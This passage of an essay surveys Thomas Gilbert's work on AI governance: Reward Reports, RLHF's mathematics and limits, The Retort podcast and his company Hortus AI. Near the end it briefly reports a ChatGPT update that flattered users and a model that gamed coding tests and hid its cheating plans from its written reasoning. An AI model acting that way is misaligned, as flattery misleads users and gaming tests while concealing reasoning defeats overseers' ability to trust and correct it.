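The matching is a little too neat, because a fleet that learned to send traffic through a quiet neighborhood could raise all three questions at once. Answering each of them requires evidence about design choices, which outsiders rarely have.

Events in California have since tested part of the forecast. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because stalled cars had got in the way of fire crews, but the state had the authority to decide. Two months later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into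 its path.

So the city did lose much of its say over its own streets, but more to the state than to a company, and a regulator proved willing to take a fleet off the road. A California law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These measures deal with how the cars behave but let the company decide what the cars optimize.

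### Reward Reports

The white paper had proposed a document to fill this gap. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template. Lambert, Dean and Zick again took part, and Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology joined them. A Reward Report has six sections:

1. *System details* names who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact.
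2. *Optimization intent* explains the goal, the measures that make up the reward, other measures worth watching, and known ways the system could go wrong.
3. *Institutional interface* lists the people and agencies involved and how someone can contest a decision.
4. *Implementation* describes the reward function, the data, the algorithm and their limits.
5. *Evaluation* covers tests before and after deployment and asks how far the results apply to real use.
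6. *System maintenance* sets a schedule for revising the report, names events that should trigger an early revision, and contains a changelog.

Datasheets and model cards already existed. A datasheet explains why and how someone collected a dataset and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's recommended uses and its performance for different groups. Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card after every update would not explain why the designers chose to optimize one thing over another, what they expected to happen, or what evidence would change their minds. The changelog in a Reward Report is meant to hold the designers to their earlier expectations.

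An invented deployment of Project Flow, a real research platform for traffic control, shows how this would work. Self-driving cars on a California freeway try to smooth out stop-and-go waves, and their reward at time t is

r(t) = v\* − |v\* − v(t)| − α Σᵢ max(h\* − hᵢ(t), 0)

Here v(t) is the speed of traffic and v\* is the desired speed, 25 meters per second. The gap between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead is hᵢ(t), in seconds, h\* is a minimum gap of one second, and α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 meters per second and two of the cars follow at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 19.92. The two cars' tailgating lowers the reward by 0.08, while slowing the traffic by one meter per second would lower it by 1. People who live beside the freeway might well object to that ratio, but they would need to see the formula to do so.

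In the changelog, the imaginary engineers find that the system earns less reward on the real road than it did in simulation. They trace this to the simulated stretch of road, which at 500 meters was too short for the waves to form, and extend it to 800 meters. The example also gives the number of 0.2-second steps in an hour as 1,800, but the correct number is 18,000.

### BlenderBot 3

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using people's reactions to its messages. Gilbert and colleagues, rather than Meta, wrote the report on it with Soham Mehta. They relied mostly on public material, including Meta's paper, blog post and model card, and had help from the BlenderBot team.

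The report identifies three possible goals for Meta's chatbot: keeping a conversation going, learning from users over time, and a sustainable mixture of the two within safety limits. Meta had not said which took priority. Users could approve or disapprove of each message and give a reason for disapproving, but had no other direct way to contest the system. They marked only about 4 percent of the larger model's messages as good, and flagged about 1 percent as off topic and another 1 percent as nonsensical or incorrect. The report warns that people may react only to exceptional messages, so the chatbot could be much less helpful than the ratings suggest.

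The report is most informative where Meta's published material has gaps. It notes that Meta had not published a retraining schedule or clear criteria for retraining, and it leaves blank the field on how the reward was measured. Its account of the reward itself is uncertain, because one section lists users' ratings among the performance measures while another describes the reward as minimizing safety risk. In January 2023 the changelog recorded no changes to BlenderBot 3. The exercise shows that careful outsiders can identify good questions from public documents but cannot answer the most important one, what the system optimizes, without the company's help.

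### Learning from environmental impact statements

In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert examine the weaknesses of such documents and compare them with environmental impact statements, which a 1970 law requires American federal agencies to prepare for major projects. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for documenting AI services, had already discussed these statements and mentioned Andrew Selbst's idea of an equivalent for algorithms.

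Mehta and colleagues draw a mixed lesson from the history. Agencies had to respond to every public comment, which opened their decisions to outsiders. The comments and replies on a Texas oil storage project filled fifteen pages in 1977, while one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. But agencies assessed effects piecemeal, and the statements often ended up justifying projects instead of holding anyone responsible for their effects.

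Mehta and colleagues see the same weakness in AI documentation. Model cards describe single components, which reveals little about a chatbot built from many interacting parts. Canada's impact assessment has the opposite fault. It covers a system's effects, often through yes-or-no questions, but requires little information about the design that might cause them. Companies must explain more under China's filing system, but two Carnegie Endowment researchers found a partly public filing on Weibo's "hot search" list so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

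They also criticize Reward Reports for not tracking performance continuously. They suggest sorting users' comments under standard measures such as those of HELM, a set of tests for language models that covers accuracy, fairness, toxicity and four other qualities. This would make thousands of comments manageable, but it fits poorly with "Hard Choices", which had valued dissent because it can challenge the basis of a design. For example, the objection that a chatbot should not be talking to children at all can't be expressed as a score for accuracy or toxicity.

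### Would companies disclose their rewards?

The other examples in the Reward Reports paper cover DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and the film recommender MovieLens. The authors wrote these themselves, as they did the BlenderBot report, but they also opened a public repository for contributions from others. The examples show that the template can fit very different systems, but they do not test the harder question of whether a company would fill it in for its own product and keep it up to date.

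Companies have reasons to disclose little in Reward Reports. A reward function can be a trade secret, and the white paper promotes the reports as "design receipts" that would help injured people sue. A firm that lists the safer alternatives it rejected gives plaintiffs useful evidence. If the reports are voluntary, cautious lawyers would probably advise companies to write as little as possible.

Companies sometimes disclose such details without a Reward Report. In 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code and the weights in its ranking formula, where a like counted for 0.5 and a reply that the original author engaged with counted for 75. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal restraining flattery. The explanation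 was close to a changelog entry, but OpenAI published it only after a public embarrassment. The BlenderBot report had listed a public controversy as a likely trigger for revision.

The system cards that AI companies publish with major models cover much of the template's evaluation section, often in far more detail than the template requires. Risk reports add an argument about how likely serious harm is. Both usually describe training in broad terms and seldom give the full reward or the alternatives the developers rejected. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not their reward functions.

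European law comes closer. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimize for, and to keep this documentation current. These requirements overlap considerably with Reward Reports, although the Act does not mention them and the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but do not have to publish it, so the people who use a model may have no way to learn what it optimizes for or to object.

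## Human feedback as governance, The Retort and Hortus AI, 2023–2026

From 2023, much of Gilbert's work dealt with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which derives a chatbot's reward from people's choices between answers. Developers turned to this method because nobody has a formula for a good answer, as engineers do for the reward in a traffic system. Gilbert came to argue that RLHF uses the public as a source of data without giving them a say in what AI is for.

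### From choices to rewards

RLHF has two steps, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe in detail. First, the developer shows raters, usually paid workers, two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It then trains a reward model to predict their choices. This is typically a language model altered so that it produces a single number, the reward, for each answer. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

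P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. For each comparison, training tries to reduce log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), with d now standing for the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. (Lambert and colleagues print eᵈ instead, a slip that would teach the model to favor whatever raters rejected.)

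In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score higher. The whole answer counts as one action and the discount factor is 1, so there is no later reward to plan for. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves too far from the original, because otherwise it may learn to write nonsense that scores well.

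If 100 raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one and 60 choose the blunt one, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60 people firmly want bluntness and 40 firmly want gentleness, or all 100 are wavering and each would pick the blunt answer six times out of ten. It therefore doesn't distinguish a real disagreement from a group that hardly cares. A developer could tell the two cases apart by recording who chose what and asking some raters twice, but the standard formula uses neither kind of information.

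The second step can then turn a modest majority preference into a nearly uniform output. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives the blunt answer e^(0.41/β) times as often as the gentle one. With β at 0.1, that ratio is about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the blunt answer 98 percent of the time and the gentle answer, which 40 people preferred, only 2 percent of the time.

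### "Entangled Preferences"

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick first called their paper "Entangled Preferences", which suits it better than the later title. They argue that RLHF combines ideas from fields with different conceptions of a good outcome.

Their history begins with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider how probable a good or evil is as well as how great it is. Jeremy Bentham later held that everything in life could be weighed in this way, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey's work gave the idea its first quantitative form. Psychologists such as Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner, meanwhile, studied how rewards shape the behavior of animals. Control engineers contributed the mathematics. In 1957 Richard Bellman published an equation for finding the best sequence of decisions, which in its simplest form is

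V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a state s is the most that any action a can yield, counting the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. RL researchers combined this definition with trial-and-error learning, and RLHF later replaced r with a model of people's choices.

Lambert and colleagues think the substitution matters because costs, rewards and preferences are different things. A cost in control engineering measures something like energy use, which has a minimum that engineers can look for. A reward in RL is a stable signal, so the same action in the same state earns the same score. A preference is a comparison someone makes at a particular moment, and it may change with experience or screen layout. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are consistent enough. One requirement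 is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert and colleagues doubt that raters' choices are always this consistent.

They list four assumptions, which academic theories state openly, and six presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating them.

| Premise | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Assumption 1: People have preferences and goals | Some behavioral economists think "preference" is just a convenient label for habits, norms and legal constraints |
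| Assumption 2: Researchers can measure all of them | People also have preferences about their own preferences and each other's |
| Assumption 3: A higher reward means better behavior | With too much training, answers keep changing without earning more reward |
| Assumption 4: A best solution exists | Energy use has a minimum, but there may be no best conversation |
| Presumption 1: Finite data are enough to find it, even in complex settings | The main successes came in games and physical systems with one clear objective |
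| Presumption 2: Reward works as a target even when preferences shift | Labeling many examples in a row may change a rater's taste |
| Presumption 3: Choices between pairs can stand for human values | The number of options and their presentation affect the choice |
| Presumption 4: One model can represent many people | Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining preferences meets every fairness criterion |
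| Presumption 5: The model's preferences come only from the raters | A reward model starts out as a language model with biases of its own |
| Presumption 6: Training draws on all preferences evenly | A choice about health care may count the same as one about food |

Developers can drop some of these presumptions. For example, a chatbot has to improve, but it does not have to be the best possible one. The fourth presumption is harder to drop because a company that trains one model for everybody has to combine people's choices somehow.

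The paper then says a developer should be able to tell outsiders who the raters are, whether they follow the company's instructions or their own values, and whether the company treats disagreement among them as noise or as information. Earlier studies had found that people and reward models agreed on roughly 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. In the invented example, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 60 of the 100 choices, so it is hard to judge whether such rates are poor without knowing why the raters disagreed.

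Lambert and colleagues also propose testing reward models directly, by comparing the scores of harmful and neutral texts and searching for odd strings that score too well, but the paper contains no such tests. Outsiders cannot probe a private reward model, though they can question a closed chatbot. Lambert pursued the proposal, and in March 2024 he and other researchers released RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

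Gilbert had a smaller part in "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", a 2023 survey led by Stephen Casper and Xander Davies that lists him fourth of 32 authors (Casper, 2023). The survey separates problems that developers can fix within RLHF from those that require a different approach. One problem in the second group is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Gilbert had been making a similar argument since "Hard Choices", but the author list does not show who contributed the point to the survey.

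### Arguing with Lambert

In September 2023 Gilbert and Lambert started a podcast, The Retort. Lambert wrote in *Announcing The Retort podcast*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that he wanted a place for people who did not want to be just on the side of AI safety or AI ethics. He listed the "politics and power" of RLHF among the topics to come. Play Podcasts' page *The Retort AI Podcast* lists 38 items, from a teaser on September 6, 2023 to an episode about Gilbert's company on February 18, 2025. The show seems to have stopped after that episode.

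The hosts disagreed most clearly about openness, in the October 6, 2023 episode. The French company Mistral had just released a language model as a download link on Twitter. Lambert said that openly available models let many more kinds of researchers look for faults, and that access to the training data would help them trace faults to their source. Gilbert was "inclined to say no" when asked whether companies should release language models this way. He thought closed companies set the pace of the market, so a slightly more open model every three months changed little. He also guessed that understanding these models would take a few orders of magnitude more researchers than the open-source community had. Lambert asked whether that was still better than leaving the work to OpenAI or Google, and Gilbert agreed that this was the question.

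This reflected a disagreement about what language models are. Gilbert called them "infrastructure in the making" and compared them to roads. He preferred "infrastructure" to "foundation model" or "frontier model", which suggest that engineers are uncovering something that already exists, whereas people build infrastructure and could have built it differently. He thought that to build it well, they have to know whom it should serve and what standards it should meet, and then check that it meets them. Lambert replied that a language model was more like Amazon's cloud computing service than a road, and that not all infrastructure is public. Their positions moved closer as they talked. Gilbert accepted that some models could stay private, and was sympathetic to Lambert's claim that outside testing would make companies' safety documents more complete.

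Lambert had the stronger argument about openness. Later that month, in "Entangled Preferences", Gilbert joined him in asking companies to release reward models so that outsiders could examine them. Gilbert's point about purpose still holds, because people can download a model without having had any say in what it does.

Gilbert had attacked the field more broadly in September 2023. In VentureBeat's *Today's AI is not science, it's alchemy*, he said AI developers worked in secret and treated intelligence as something that would emerge from enough data and computing power. He said many claims about extinction risk lacked rigorous evidence but deserved scientific investigation. He objected to making them a political priority while the public could only guess at what companies were doing.

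Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, soon mocked people who dismiss "bona fide engineering" because they think theory has magical properties. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* notes that LeCun may not have had Gilbert's interview in mind. The engineers have won this argument on capabilities, because models have improved enormously since 2023 without a complete theory of how they work. Gilbert's complaint about secrecy does not depend on how capable the models are.

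### Consumers and citizens

Gilbert makes his clearest case for treating feedback as a form of governance in *AI of, by, and for the People*, an article he wrote with Jiri Rutner of the San José city manager's office for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies. They argue that finetuning (the further training that adapts a language model, of which RLHF is one kind) collects people's preferences as individual consumers, while values such as privacy, autonomy and equity matter to them as citizens. A rater is asked which of two answers she would rather receive, for example, but not whether landlords should use the same model to screen tenants.

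The companies then release the model worldwide, although only a small set of people supplied the feedback. Nondisclosure agreements and financial incentives hold back the scientists who could examine it. Gilbert (2025) argues in *A Sustainable Path for AI Development to Empower Communities* that RLHF makes the public a "passive data source" for goals that companies have already chosen.

Gilbert and Rutner go too far when they call finetuning "blind" to citizens' values. Companies give raters written instructions, which can tell them to mark down answers that invade someone's privacy. But this strengthens the political point, because whoever picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their choices sets rules for everyone who later uses the model, and most of those people had no part in setting them.

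Their alternative is called Public and Responsible AI through Societal Empowerment, or PRAISE. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about eviction. In the first of four steps, "distill", a public body specifies what the chatbot is for, perhaps including a rule that it must pass urgent cases to a caseworker. In "disclose", the city decides what it needs to know, such as how often the chatbot gets a court deadline wrong in Spanish, and the company has to answer. The public then deliberates about whether and how to go ahead. Finally, the company deploys the system and is accountable for making it work the way the public decided.

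This is quite practical for a city buying a chatbot, since the city is the customer and can refuse to pay. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model with users in many countries, because no public body buys it on behalf of them all. Gilbert and Rutner admit that even within one area, police may answer to the city, health services to the county and courts to the state. They recommend coordination but do not say who decides when the agencies, or the residents, disagree.

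PRAISE also relies on public bodies to act for the public. Gilbert gave the New York City Council a good reason to be cautious about this the day after he announced his company. In *Testimony by Thomas Gilbert, Founder and CEO of Hortus AI* (Gilbert, 2025), he recalled how Robert Moses rebuilt the city in the name of public safety, and how Jane Jacobs answered that streets become safe when residents and shopkeepers use and watch them. He supported three bills that would make the police report on their surveillance technology, including through regular audits of facial recognition. Moses was a public official and the police are a public agency, so residents need a way to challenge the city as well as its suppliers.

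### A tool, and what has changed since 2023

Engineers can reply that this is a lot of political theory to attach to a training method. A guest on the podcast SuperDataScience said in 2024 that "RLHF is a tool" for changing models in useful ways. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant said RLHF was more flexible than training on sample dialogues, including for stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things. The engineers' reply is right for much of what RLHF does, such as getting a model to follow a requested format. But the chatbot example supports Gilbert, because someone has to decide what is controversial.

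Developers now also train models heavily on rewards from programs that check whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert discussed such rewards, along with AI judges, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. This shift has made part of "Entangled Preferences" outdated, since whether an arithmetic answer is correct does not depend on a rater's taste.

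AI feedback has made Gilbert's description of raters as the source of a model's values even less accurate. In 2023 Lambert and colleagues worried that artificial preference data would make models unstable, but developers have since made wide use of AI judges. These judges still need instructions, so decisions that once lay partly with thousands of raters now lie more with the few people who write those instructions. This makes Gilbert's question about who decides more pressing.

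OpenAI released its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024, and Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. "Entangled Preferences" had asked companies to tell users which preferences a model is meant to have. These documents do much of this, but they do less for participation. Gilbert and Lambert had devoted a September 2024 episode, "Claude Needs a Constitutional Convention", to participation, and Metacast's *The Retort AI Podcast* summarizes one of its themes as why disclosing the outcome of a process is not enough. Lawfare lists similar worries about Anthropic's new constitution, including that its values may be too Western and that the company's commercial incentives may conflict with its mission.

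Wider participation is possible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model, and Anthropic then trained the model on those principles. The company still designed the exercise and decided how to use the results.

The strongest evidence for Gilbert's case is that models learn to do whatever scores well, whether people or programs grade them. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 showed this with users' ratings. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to make automatic coding tests pass without solving the problems. When they penalized it for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to leave the plans out of its written reasoning and kept cheating. So developers who replace human raters with a program still need to ask what the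 reward measures. But this failure is technical as well as political, and a public vote on the reward would not have prevented it.

### Hortus AI and Trellis

Gilbert's company, Hortus AI, is his attempt to put these ideas into practice. Built In SF's *Hortus AI* lists it as founded in 2024, with headquarters in New York and a second office in Oakland. He announced the company in February 2025, in the last episode of The Retort. The Retort's *Tom leaves stealth* (2025) describes the company's mission as making AI accountable to local communities.

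Hortus AI's product is Trellis, which the company calls the "consumer reports" for AI tools. Hortus says Trellis matches more than 2,000 tools with over 750 uses in areas such as housing, education and criminal justice. Gilbert presented it to public officials in an online workshop on October 30, 2025. According to InnovateUS's *Smarter AI Procurement* (2025), Trellis ranks vendors by how well they fit public interests and helps officials early in a purchase, when they are comparing products and collecting documentation.

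His advice to officials is mostly about vendors. In another workshop, described in InnovateUS's *Ensuring Successful AI Adoption*, he cited as a warning Air Canada's chatbot, which had promised customers refunds that the airline did not intend to pay. He recommended independent audits and impact assessments, and wanted communities "to decide what their own problems are before they seek out solutions".

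Trellis is more modest than PRAISE, in which the public specifies what a company should build. It helps officials choose among products that companies have already built. Gilbert and Rutner had criticized Meta's openly available models for giving users more choice but no voice, and the same objection applies to a marketplace. But governments buy on a large scale, and if many asked vendors the same questions before signing, some vendors would probably change their products.

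There is little public evidence for judging the company in 2026. Its figures for tools and uses are self-reported and measure the size of a catalog. Neither Built In SF nor InnovateUS names a government that has bought a tool through Trellis or reports how such a tool affected residents.
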